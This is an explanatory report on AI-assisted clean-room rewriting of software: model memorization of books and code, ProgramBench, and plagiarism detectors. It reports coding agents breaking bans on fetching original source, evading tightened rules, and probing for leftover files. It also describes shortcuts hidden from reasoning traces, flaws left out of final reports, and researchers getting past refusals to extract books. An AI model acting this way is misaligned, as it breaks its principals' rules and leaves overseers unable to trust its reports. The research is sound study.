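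It is hard to say how many copies of a text would be enough to detect it in a commercial model. Wei and colleagues could almost perfectly detect texts with 64 copies in the training data of a model trained on 500 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many, so the same share of the data would be about 1,900 copies. But commercial models can be much larger than the ones Wei and colleagues trained, which makes them memorize more. The texts Wei and colleagues inserted were English prose and test questions, so the thresholds for code may differ.

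### Extracting books from commercial models

The most striking evidence about commercial models comes from books. Ahmed and colleagues tested four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched almost exactly. The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

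| Model | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show that it memorized less, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The book was also an unusually favorable case for extraction, since most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, gave models a summary of each passage and its first sentence and asked them to write the passage. A second language model compared the result with the original and gave hints about what was missing or wrong, without quoting the text. The first model then tried again, up to five times. With this method, Claude 3.7 produced about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from the first Harry Potter book, compared with 75 for the best of the other methods they tried.

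To check whether the hints supplied the answer, Duarte and colleagues tested five books published after the models' training had ended. They got at most one matching passage per book from each model, so the hints alone could not have produced the thousands of passages from older books. Haviv and colleagues raised a similar concern about extraction, objecting that a researcher may provide part of what it appears to find.

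In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full text. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In the main experiment, all the examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors, sampled 100 answers for each excerpt, and measured how much of each book appeared in the answers in matching runs of at least five words.

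Before finetuning, GPT-4o's answers covered an average of 7.4% of each of the 81 books in the study, and no match was longer than 26 words. After finetuning on one author's books, the three models covered an average of 48.5% of each book by other authors, and some matches ran to more than 460 words. The models had not seen the tested books during finetuning, so they must have memorized the text earlier. Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well on the one book the researchers tried, but finetuning on machine-written stories had little effect.

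The averages overstate the result, because about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words. Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorization, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

### What carries over from books to code

Models learn code and prose through the same kind of training, so they should memorize code too, and the functions that Meeus and colleagues extracted confirm that they do. Repetition probably increases memorization of code as it does of prose. Liu and colleagues found that models memorized popular books more, while Wei and colleagues found little difference between popular and unpopular books that appeared equally often. Together, these results suggest that popularity increases memorization mainly by increasing the number of copies, and the same should be true of popular libraries.

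The percentages for novels do not carry over to code. A famous novel has one standard text, whereas a library changes with every release, so a model may retain a mixture of versions. Code is also easier to predict than prose. In the study by Meeus and colleagues, reference models reproduced up to 4.3% of the functions almost word for word before the later stage of training, though they may have seen some of that code earlier. A five-token match between two Python programs is even weaker evidence of memorization than a five-word match with a novel, which is already weak.

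Some parts of a code file are also much easier to memorize than others. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), a study of differential privacy as a way to limit memorization, found that models memorized licence texts far more often than any other kind of snippet. They also memorized documentation, data structures and unique code, though mostly as near matches. A model's ability to recite the LGPL is therefore not evidence that it memorized a library released under that licence.

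In the finetuning study, Liu and colleagues gave each model a description of a passage, and the model answered with the author's own words. A clean-room specification also describes an existing work, so it might prompt a model to recall the original code in the same way, though none of the book studies tested this. An ordinary coding agent may also behave more like GPT-4o did before finetuning, when the descriptions produced only short matches.

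Liu and colleagues also found that the three models, each from a different company, had memorized largely the same books, and even the same words. Someone who wants a control like the third microcode in *NEC v. Intel* for an AI rewrite can't safely get one by giving the specification to another company's model, because both models may have memorized the same library.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

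If a model produces a long, unpredictable passage that was not in its prompt or in anything it could look up, it has memorized that passage. The model may have memorized a passage even if a test fails to extract it, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or tried too few times, or the model may have refused. Wei and colleagues say their tests give only a lower bound on memorization.

The amount of text extracted from a model can be far below the amount it has memorized, as tests of Llama-3.1-405B show. Meta published this model both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Liu and colleagues extracted up to 92% of a book from the first version, by their five-word measure. They extracted 10.5% to 24.5% from the assistant, and 49.7% to 80.3% after finetuning it on Murakami. Most of the memorized text was still in the assistant's weights before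 this finetuning, although it seldom appeared in the output.

The choice of measure can also change the answer. In one of Wei and colleagues' models, loss showed memorization of Wikipedia passages that had four copies in the training data, but exact reproduction began to show it only at 16 copies.

A developer can therefore use these tests to rule a model out of a clean room but not to clear it. Blanchard could have tested Claude's memory of chardet more thoroughly by giving it the first halves of functions from version 5.2.0 and sampling many continuations. As a control, he could have included functions written after Claude's training ended.

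### Looking for memory in an agent's work

These tests all measure what a model can reproduce when someone prompts it to. Anyone running a clean room also needs to know whether an agent drew on its memory during the actual job. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) investigated this while testing whether coding agents could rebuild AI tools used in biology. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit SecureBio, gave each agent training data and either a paper about the tool or only the paper's abstract. The agents could not access the original code or browse the web.

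Two of the tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, have public code that the agents' models may have trained on. The third is a commercial molecule-design tool whose code is secret. The researchers used two methods to check 72 attempts for signs of prior knowledge.

For the first check, a language model read the record of each attempt and looked for details of the original code, other than standard programming choices, that the agent had not been given. It reported clear evidence only if the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. Otherwise, it could report suggestive evidence or none.

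The second check measured what share of the tokens in the agent's code fell within runs of at least 25 tokens that appear verbatim in the public code. It could not cover the commercial tool.

| Tool | Attempts with clear evidence | Attempts with suggestive evidence | Highest average overlap for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 7 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 6.3% |
| RFdiffusion3 | 0 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 0.3% |
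| Commercial tool | 0 of 24 | 3 of 24 | Not measured |

ProteinMPNN came out in 2022, three years before RFdiffusion3, and other people have reimplemented it more often, so it is probably the tool the models know best. The highest overlap, 6.3%, came from Claude Opus 5 when it had only the abstract. That is far above the RFdiffusion3 figures, which roughly show how much overlap to expect from a model with little memory of the code.

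The two checks sometimes gave different results. The judge flagged five of the six attempts at ProteinMPNN by the model Qwen3.8-2.4T, although the model's code had almost no exact overlap with the original. The agent may have remembered the design and written its own code, as in functional memorization, or the judge may have been wrong. The judge was a weaker model than some of the agents it assessed, and it also flagged three attempts at the commercial tool, whose code no model should have seen.

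Muthupandiyan and colleagues report moderate evidence of memorization for ProteinMPNN and little for the other two tools, but they could not determine how much memorization contributed to the agents' success. Both checks would be easy to add to a clean-room rewrite, because the developer already has the agent's session records and can usually get the original code. However, an agent that recalls a design without mentioning it and then implements it in different code could still pass both.

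## Will an agent keep to the separation it is told to keep?

Coding agents do not reliably follow a rule against looking at the original source. In one test with internet access, three of four models appeared to break such a rule in 20% to 36% of tasks. A developer can prevent this by cutting off the network, but has no comparable way to stop an agent from using what its model has memorized.

An agent can therefore meet a clean-room rule in form only in several ways:

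- It reads the forbidden source, perhaps from a copy that the developer overlooked, and then writes a version that looks new.
- It reads nothing forbidden but follows source code that its model memorized in training.
- It leaves a record that mentions neither, so a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

### A test that bans looking up the source

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large-scale test of a clean-room rule. It uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. An agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code for a program that behaves the same way. Similarly, when World Programming studied the SAS software, it could run the program but not see its code.

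To keep the original code out of reach, the researchers compiled each program in one container, an isolated environment on a computer, and moved only the finished program and its documentation into a new one. In earlier trials they had built the program and then deleted the source, but agents found leftover build files and caches. The researchers also set the program's permissions so that the agent could run the file but not read it, which prevents decompilation.

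A separate agent, which could see the source, wrote tests that compare the new program's output with the original's. There are almost 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program, and the agent doing the rewrite never sees them.

The instructions forbid the agent to look for the source online, download it through a package manager, decompile the program or submit a disguised copy of it. They also address memory by requiring the agent to work "from behavioral observation alone" even "if you recognize what the executable is". The instructions warn that a judge will disqualify cheats and post their logs on "an online wall of shame".

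In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Later models do much better. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 randomly chosen programs. It passed an average of 79.5% of the tests when working alone and 84.2% when it could delegate work to subagents. With subagents and a much larger budget, it passed a median of 94% of the tests on three hard programs.

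These later figures are average shares of tests passed, so they are not comparable with the 3%. But they mean a developer can now keep an agent away from the source code and still get a mostly working program.

### How often agents looked anyway

In early trials without an explicit ban, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes worked out which project a program came from by reading its help text, then downloaded the source from GitHub. Yang and colleagues later tested whether a ban would be enough by giving four models the rules but leaving the internet connected. Nine AI judges from three model families read the log of each attempt, and an attempt counted as cheating if at least five of them found that the agent had looked up source code or wrapped the original program.

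| Model | Tasks in which the judges found cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT 5 mini | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |

Looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the violations by the three models with the higher rates. Some agents copied the project from GitHub. Others installed it with a package manager and read the copy on disk. A reviewer checking the log for visits to GitHub might miss the second method.

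The rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for these three models. Some of the disagreements were about conduct that a clean room might allow. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source of libraries stored on the machine, but not handlr's own source. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. In another case, the agent read a project's published documentation online, and four judges objected. Reading a dependency or a manual does not expose an agent to the original code, so the table may overstate how often agents were exposed to it. Anyone running a clean room should decide in advance whether agents may read such material.

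Yang and colleagues tried writing more precise rules, but more capable models found ways around them. The researchers called this "a cat-and-mouse game" and turned off internet access for the main test.

Newer models still try to find original code, though some do so far more than others. In one experiment, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents fill in missing code in well-known C and C++ projects. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source in 50% of its attempts at the task, compared with at most 3.5% for any other agent. None of them succeeded, because the containers had no network access. These were ordinary coding tasks rather than clean rooms, so the figures suggest what an agent might do by default if nobody blocks it, not how often it would break a rule.

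### How a rule can disappear during a long job

A rewrite can take hours and produce more text than fits in the model's context window. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software usually prompts the model to summarize its work, clears the window and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. If the clean-room rule was in the user's first message and the summary leaves it out, the agent continues without the rule.

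Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how many of an agent's instructions were missing from successive summaries on three ProgramBench programs. They grouped the instructions into three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarization prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

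| Model | Average number of rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A clean-room rule is the kind of instruction that summaries tend to lose. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but it usually cannot learn from them that it must not open the old source code.

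It is less clear that dropping a rule from a summary leads an agent to break it. Among attempts with no violation before the first summary, Salle and colleagues found that agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. There were only 26 violations, all of the internet ban, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

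Claude Opus 4.6 often broke the rules while they were still in its context window. In 10 of the 12 attempts with violations, the first violation came before its context was summarized, so better summaries would not have prevented it. That violation typically came within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

A rule can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on ProgramBench. Each worker received its own subtask but not the full task description, so it would learn of a ban only if the lead agent or the worker's standing instructions repeated it. Subagents do break rules, as they did when they fetched old chardet files.

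A developer can partly fix both problems by putting the clean-room rule in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, and repeating it to every subagent. The software in Salle and colleagues' tests kept the system prompt after each summary. This keeps the rule in view, but the agent may still disobey it.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

To follow ProgramBench's instruction about recognizing a program, a model must set aside part of what it knows. Researchers have studied similar instructions in forecasting, where they test models on past events to avoid waiting for new ones. They tell the model to imagine an earlier date and use only what people knew then, but the model may have learned the outcome in training.

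Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models told to respect an earlier cutoff date still predicted economic data with the accuracy one would expect from recall. Hiding identifying details was not reliable either, because the models could often work them out from small clues. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore later knowledge did not forecast as if they lacked it, even when their written reasoning did not mention later events.

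The comparison with code holds in one important respect, which is that an instruction does not change the model's weights, so the knowledge in them can still influence the output. Hiding a library's name may not help much either. If Claude Opus 4.5 could identify a project from its help text, a model might also recognize a library from a detailed specification.

Coding differs from forecasting in other respects. A forecaster can use a single remembered fact, such as an unemployment rate, whereas following a program closely requires remembering many details. A forecaster also has no legitimate way of knowing the outcome, while a programmer in a clean room may use any general knowledge of programming. A coding agent would therefore have to be told to use everything it knows except what it learned from one library, and it may have no way of telling where a given piece of knowledge came from.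 The forecasting studies are good reason not to rely on an instruction, but we can't infer from them how often a coding agent would follow remembered code.

In a related experiment, Sun and colleagues gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one with secure existing code and one with similar but insecure code. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing code was insecure. Warning agents to be careful about existing code reduced the difference for every agent but never eliminated it. These agents could see the insecure code, and remembered code might be easier or harder to disregard.

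Some ProgramBench attempts also showed signs of memorization. Salle and colleagues' categories of violation include "memorized reproduction", in which an agent without network access recreates the original's source structure and exact filenames. A user running a program seldom sees the names of its source files, so memory is the most likely explanation for an exact match.

Most of the successful rewrites in Yang and colleagues' study did not look like this. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median was 3 code files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the originals. The researchers also required models to use a different programming language from the original, which should stop them from simply repeating memorized code. Under this requirement, scores fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and hardly changed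 for the rest.

If the models had depended heavily on word-for-word recall, scores should have fallen more widely. But a model can translate a remembered design into another language, as in Corbet's example of chardet rewritten in Lisp. Averages over whole programs also cannot rule out a few memorized functions.

### What a transcript can leave out

An agent's software logs the commands that the model issues and the results that come back. If the log is complete, it is good evidence of what the agent read. The session record may also include messages to the user and a reasoning trace, which is the text that a model writes while working out what to do. The model writes both itself, and they may not mention everything that affected the code.

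The use of memorized code is especially easy to miss because recall doesn't require a separate step. An agent has to issue a command to read a file, and that command appears in the log, but it can reproduce a remembered function just by generating tokens. In the date example from the first section, an agent could name its list `bits` because the original did, without ever writing that it remembered the original. A trace that doesn't mention the old library is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't draw on it.

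A reviewer's findings also depend on which text they can see. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents rarely wrote in ordinary messages that they recalled the original code, but 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning traces contained such statements. A reviewer who saw only the messages would have missed most of them, and some companies provide their models' reasoning only in encrypted or summarized form. A statement of recall also doesn't prove that the model remembers the code, because the model may be wrong. Sun and colleagues had difficulty checking the statements because they could not tell which version of the code the model was recalling.

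Training can also change what a model writes about its behavior without improving the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

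Google's example was about shortcuts in general, not remembered code, but the same thing could plausibly happen if a company penalized its model for writing that it recognized a copyrighted program. The traces would contain fewer such statements, and a clean-room reviewer would lose some of the best available evidence that the model remembered the program.

Asking an agent directly can reveal more than its final report does. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, but no agent had raised the problem in its final message in more than 11.8% of cases. They asked in a separate branch of the session, after the code was finished. Someone checking a rewrite could use the same method to ask whether the agent recognized the program and which existing code its version resembles. If the agent names a library,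 the reviewer can compare the rewrite with it, but a denial would be much less informative.

### Two agents on the same model

Some people propose to solve the problem by dividing the work between agents, as Compaq divided it between programmers. The best-known example is Malus, a website that advertises "clean room as a service". Dylan Ayrey, who founded Truffle Security, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations, launched it at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. According to Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026), they presented it as a way to use AI to repeat Phoenix's work on the IBM BIOS.

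Accounts differ on whether Malus is a real service. Willison (2026) called it "brutal satire" and admitted it took him a moment to confirm it was a joke. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain* describes it as a mock website for a fake service. But 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that it is both satirical and fully functional, and will produce a new version of a program for a small price.

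The procedure is worth examining even if Malus is a joke, because anyone with a coding agent can set up something similar. Elektroda's *Malus.sh* explains that one team studies only a program's documentation and public behavior, and a separate team writes the new version from scratch. Suppose that both teams consist of agents running on the same model. Starting a second session separates some of the routes by which the old code could reach the implementation team, but not all of them:

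| Where the old code might be | Does starting a second session keep it out? |
|---|---|
| The first agent's context window | Yes, except for what the first agent passes on |
| Files on the machine | Only if the second agent has its own container |
| The web and package registries | Only if the developer blocks access |
| The model's weights | No |

Using ordinary subagents does not keep the files separate. In Codex, the OpenAI product that Lyu and colleagues studied, each subagent has its own conversation but works in the same container and folder as the main agent. If the main agent saves notes on the old source there, a subagent can open them.

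A better setup would give each agent its own container, but both would still run on the same weights. The agent writing the new code would therefore still have whatever the model memorized of the original during training, unlike Phoenix's programmer, who had never seen IBM's code.

Even if the first agent has read only the documentation, its specification may include internal details that the documentation does not mention, if its model remembers the source. A monitor should treat such details as a warning sign and remove any that the new program does not need. If the monitor is another session of the same model, it may not notice that a familiar detail came from the old library.

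### What sandboxing can enforce

A sandbox, a container with restricted access to files and the network, enforces part of the separation. In this respect, an AI clean room can be stricter than a human one. Compaq had to trust its second programmer not to look at IBM's manual at home. An agent without network access can't read anything outside its container, regardless of what it has been told or what its last summary left out. The failed retrieval attempts in Sun and colleagues' study show that such a barrier can work even when an agent keeps trying to get past it.

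The barrier has to cover more than the project folder. Given the problems Yang and colleagues encountered, a developer should build the implementation team's container from scratch, leave out the old project's history and package caches, and block network access. The developer should also save the container's starting contents and settings, along with the command log, so that an outsider can check what the agent could have read, without relying on the model's account.

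The records should also cover the specification team, because a clean second session does not excuse earlier misconduct. In *Atari v. Nintendo*, the court counted Atari's way of obtaining the source code against the company. If the first agent downloaded a leaked program or copied protected code into the specification, the second agent's log might record only that it read the specification.

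## Does a low similarity score show that a rewrite is independent?

A low similarity score is weak evidence that a rewrite is independent. In a recent test, coding agents that had the original source code open often produced rewrites that scored as low as unrelated programs. The score is better evidence of how much of the original code remains, although it misses much of the structure that copyright may also protect.

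One reason developers rely on similarity scores is that a plagiarism detector needs only the two programs, whereas a log has to cover the whole rewrite. Blanchard conceded that his rewrite of chardet had lacked a strict separation and instead offered JPlag's scores as evidence of independence.

### How JPlag compares two programs

JPlag converts each program into a list of tokens. Each token stands for a piece of syntax, such as an assignment, a function call or the start of a loop, and is different from the tokens that language models read. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen explain in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* that JPlag ignores spacing, comments and names, which a plagiarist can easily change.

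JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that appears in both programs, wherever it appears, and marks it as matched. It repeats this with the remaining tokens until it finds no run above a minimum length. The minimum prevents short, common sequences from counting as matches. It was originally nine tokens and is now 12 for Python. If *M* is the number of tokens matched in each program, the similarity score is:

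```
2 × M / (tokens in program A + tokens in program B)
```

The date function from the first section contains these lines:

```python
bits = text.replace("/", "-").split("-")
if len(bits) != 3:
    return None
```

Renaming `bits` would not change the tokens, so the score would still be 100%. But suppose someone also breaks the work into smaller steps:

```python
text = text.replace("/", "-")
parts = text.split("-")
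count = len(parts)
if count != 3:
    return None
```

In a simplified set of tokens, the two versions look like this:

```
original: ASSIGN CALL CALL IF CALL RETURN END-IF
rewrite:  ASSIGN CALL ASSIGN CALL ASSIGN CALL IF RETURN END-IF
```

If matches of any length counted, JPlag could match all seven of the original's tokens, and the score would be 2 × 7 / (7 + 9), or 88%. But the versions share no run longer than two tokens, so requiring matches of at least three tokens reduces the score to zero, even though the rewrite does the same things in the same order. *Same Same But Different* (2025) describes how restructuring defeats detectors by breaking matches into pieces too short to count.

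MOSS, another widely used detector, compares samples of the code called fingerprints. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. MOSS removes spacing and comments, then converts every overlapping stretch of, say, five characters into a number. It slides a window of four numbers along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window as a fingerprint. With these settings, any shared passage of at least eight characters produces a shared fingerprint. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken designed the method in *Winnowing* to find even small partial copies in large collections.

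### What the detectors were built to catch

Both tools became popular with teachers looking for copied programming assignments. To test JPlag, Prechelt and colleagues asked volunteers to copy a program and disguise it. Most spent 7 to 40 minutes on this. JPlag reliably detected more than 90% of the 77 plagiarized programs across all their test sets.

Many volunteers changed the formatting, names or comments, but none of these changes hid the code. Replacing one kind of loop with another or moving part of a calculation into a new variable did hide the affected passage, but few volunteers made enough of these changes to hide a whole program.

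In the technical report *JPlag* (2000), Prechelt and colleagues wrote that a score of 0% or 5% "clearly is no plagiarism". That was a reasonable conclusion about student work, because disguising a program so thoroughly would take more work than doing the assignment. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025), Sağlam and Schmid point out that detectors depend on this difference in effort, and that automated tools have removed it.

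Sağlam and Schmid tested two improvements to JPlag. One removes useless statements and undoes reordering before the comparison, and the other joins matches separated by small gaps. The improvements widened the difference between plagiarized and unrelated programs by up to 99.65 percentage points when the disguise was inserted statements, but by at most 22 points for restructured code and 19 points for code disguised by AI. Better detectors may help, but AI rewriting is one of the harder disguises to undo.

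### Rewrites made with the original open

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) deliberately let agents read the original code to test what a low similarity score can show. If rewrites by agents with full access also score low, a low score cannot rule out access.

The researchers chose six popular Python projects under copyleft licences. For each project, an operator opened a copy, pasted in a request for an AI agent to rewrite it, and asked the agent to repair the new version until it passed a fixed set of tests. The operator never edited the code, and no prompt asked the agent to hide copying.

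There were 69 rewrites in all. The first 15 were versions of Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping program, by five agents with three different prompts. The median similarity score was 64% when the prompt asked for a line-by-line rewrite with the same file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a new architecture from the ground up. The median rewriting session took 18 minutes, and all 15 versions passed the tests after repairs.

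Three agents produced the other 54 rewrites by following the ground-up prompt three times on each of the six projects. Of these, 42 had similarity scores below 25%, and 34 of the 42 also passed the tests. Six scored below 5%. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the original programs' lines, so a rewrite that passed might not be a full replacement.

The 25% threshold is arbitrary, but the researchers also used JPlag to compare unrelated code. Rewrites of different projects scored at most 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own original. Chardet's reported maximum of about 1.3% is lower than any of the 54 scores, but it too is within the range for unrelated code.

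These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly a low score supports independence. Suppose every independent rewrite would score 10.5% or less. About 41% of the rewrites made with the original open also scored that low, so such a score would be about 2.5 times as likely for an independent rewrite as for one made with the original open. Someone who had thought copying twice as likely as independence would now consider the two about equally likely. The score could be weaker evidence than this, because independent programs that do the same job may resemble each other more than unrelated programs do.

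### The same request can produce very different scores

The scores also varied widely when the researchers repeated exactly the same request:

| Project | Median score | Lowest | Highest | Agents with scores on both sides of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 9.1% | 1.8% | 29.4% | 1 of 3 |
| Algo (private networks) | 6.8% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 1 of 3 |
| AgenticSeek (web browsing and coding agent) | 14.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% | 1 of 3 |
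| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 16.5% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 1 of 3 |
| PDFMathTranslate (document translation) | 11.1% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 0 of 3 |
| Heretic (removing refusals from language models) | 26.0% | 5.5% | 80.4% | 3 of 3 |

Claude's three rewrites of Algo, for example, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs of the same agent on the same project accounted for 61% of the variation in all 54 scores. The choice of project accounted for 14%, the choice of agent for 0.1%, and the combination of project and agent for the remaining 25%. In 7 of the 18 combinations, the three scores fell on both sides of the 25% threshold.

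Part of this variation arose because the agent left some of the original files in place in the Heretic rewrite that scored 80.4%. But when the researchers excluded Heretic, differences between identical runs still accounted for 52% of the variation. The result also holds with JPlag's maximum score instead of its average. By that measure, 35 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25%, and 10 of the 18 combinations had rewrites on both sides of the threshold.

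A developer could run an agent several times and publish only the rewrite with the lowest score. For every combination of project and agent, the lowest score from three runs was 17.2% or less. A score of 17% would therefore be no evidence of independence if the developer had picked the lowest-scoring of three rewrites. Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking how many rewrites the developer generated and how they chose the one they published.

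### Looking for other traces of the original

A rewrite might contain evidence of its origin that JPlag ignores. Moumoula and colleagues checked how many of the original's outside libraries each rewrite still imported. They also listed distinctive details of each original, such as unusual strings, numbers and settings, and checked how many remained in the rewrite.

Rewrites contained an average of 53.6% of their original's imports and 47.7% of its distinctive details, compared with 9.8% and 12.7% for unrelated projects. But any face-swapping program is likely to use the same few image-processing libraries. One of the researchers therefore wrote a new version of each program from the tests and a description of its capabilities. These control programs contained about as many of the original's imports as the agents' rewrites did. On a larger list of distinctive details, the control programs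 contained 49.7% and the rewrites 44.5%.

The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) to measure how well these traces separate rewrites from controls. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Imports had an AUROC of 0.45 and distinctive details 0.40, so neither did better than guessing.

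The controls are the weakest part of the study. In NEC's case against Intel, the engineer who wrote NEC's control had seen neither company's microcode, whereas the researcher who wrote these six controls had read the original programs. The researcher also added to the controls after seeing the first results, and on Deep-Live-Cam this changed whether the rewrites or the control kept more details. With only six controls, the 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.40 runs from 0.15 to 0.67. Better controls might still reveal a useful signal. The study does show that a comparison with unrelated programs can make the requirements of a task look like signs of copying.

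### Can a detector find the source of a rewrite?

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of detectors on rewrites of 282 Python and Java repositories. An agent first studied each original, described what its modules did and recorded examples of its behavior. The researchers then hid the source code. The agent wrote new modules from the descriptions, combined them and repaired the result until it passed tests based on the original. Some rewrites kept the original language, and others were in JavaScript.

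In one task, the detectors had to distinguish pairs of repositories with a shared origin from pairs without one. In another, they had to pick the source of a rewrite from 20 candidates, several of which were independent programs of the same kind. The strongest detectors were language models that convert code into lists of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. Some of the results were:

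| Detector | What it compares | AUROC for pairs | True source ranked first | Credited with finding the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-set Jaccard | Which words appear | 0.288 | 0% | 0% |
| TF-IDF | How often words appear, with more weight on rare ones | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Patterns learned from code | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
| UniXcoder | Patterns learned from code | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |

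UniXcoder's 22% is well above the 5% expected from guessing. But one of the 20 candidates always comes first, even if none is the source, so ranking first is not enough to show where a program came from. Hu and colleagues therefore gave credit only if the rewrite also resembled its source more closely than any independent program did. They call this requirement the independent-code reference band. For a source *s* and a set of independent programs *N* in the same field, the band is:

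```
band(s) = the highest similarity between s and any program in N
```

For example, a rewrite of jwcrypto, a Python library for signing and encrypting data, had a UniXcoder similarity of 0.814 to the original. The rewrite did come from jwcrypto, but its score was no evidence of this, because one of the independent programs in the comparison scored 0.948.

The band is a demanding standard because one very similar competitor is enough to raise it. The rewrites were also typically about 1% the size of the originals, since they reproduced only the behavior that the tests covered, and some did not reproduce all of that. A complete replacement might be easier to trace. But when the researchers compared 88 rewrites with just the parts of the originals that the tests used, UniXcoder's scores exceeded the band for only five.

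In a smaller experiment, the detectors did distinguish code by agents that could read the source from code by agents that could not. For 29 projects, Hu and colleagues asked one agent to disguise the existing source code and others to work only from a statement of purpose and recorded inputs and outputs. TF-IDF separated the two groups perfectly, and UniXcoder had an AUROC of 0.93. But the comparison included only the 15 projects where the disguised code ran, and most of that code failed its tests.

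This experiment suggests that reading the source can leave traces that are detectable by comparison with a suitable control. However, an AI control may resemble a rewrite for reasons other than having read the source. Pairs of versions that agents wrote from the same inputs and outputs had a median TF-IDF similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.17 between the disguised code and its source.

### Is this code laundering or a clean room?

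A lawyer might call Hu and colleagues' "code laundering" procedure a clean room, because the sessions that write the new code receive only a description of the original.

Hu and colleagues count every rewrite as derived from its source because the description used to write it came from the source. By this definition, Compaq's BIOS was derived from IBM's, since Compaq's specification writer had read IBM's code. Even a rewrite from a description based only on running the original would not count as independent. Copyright law uses the narrower definition from *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, which requires a derivative work to contain protected expression from the original. The researchers acknowledge the difference, writing that their records are "not legal determinations of ownership or infringement".

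Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "derived", which *Launder-Bench* uses to describe the code's history. That history matters as evidence but does not by itself make a rewrite unlawful.

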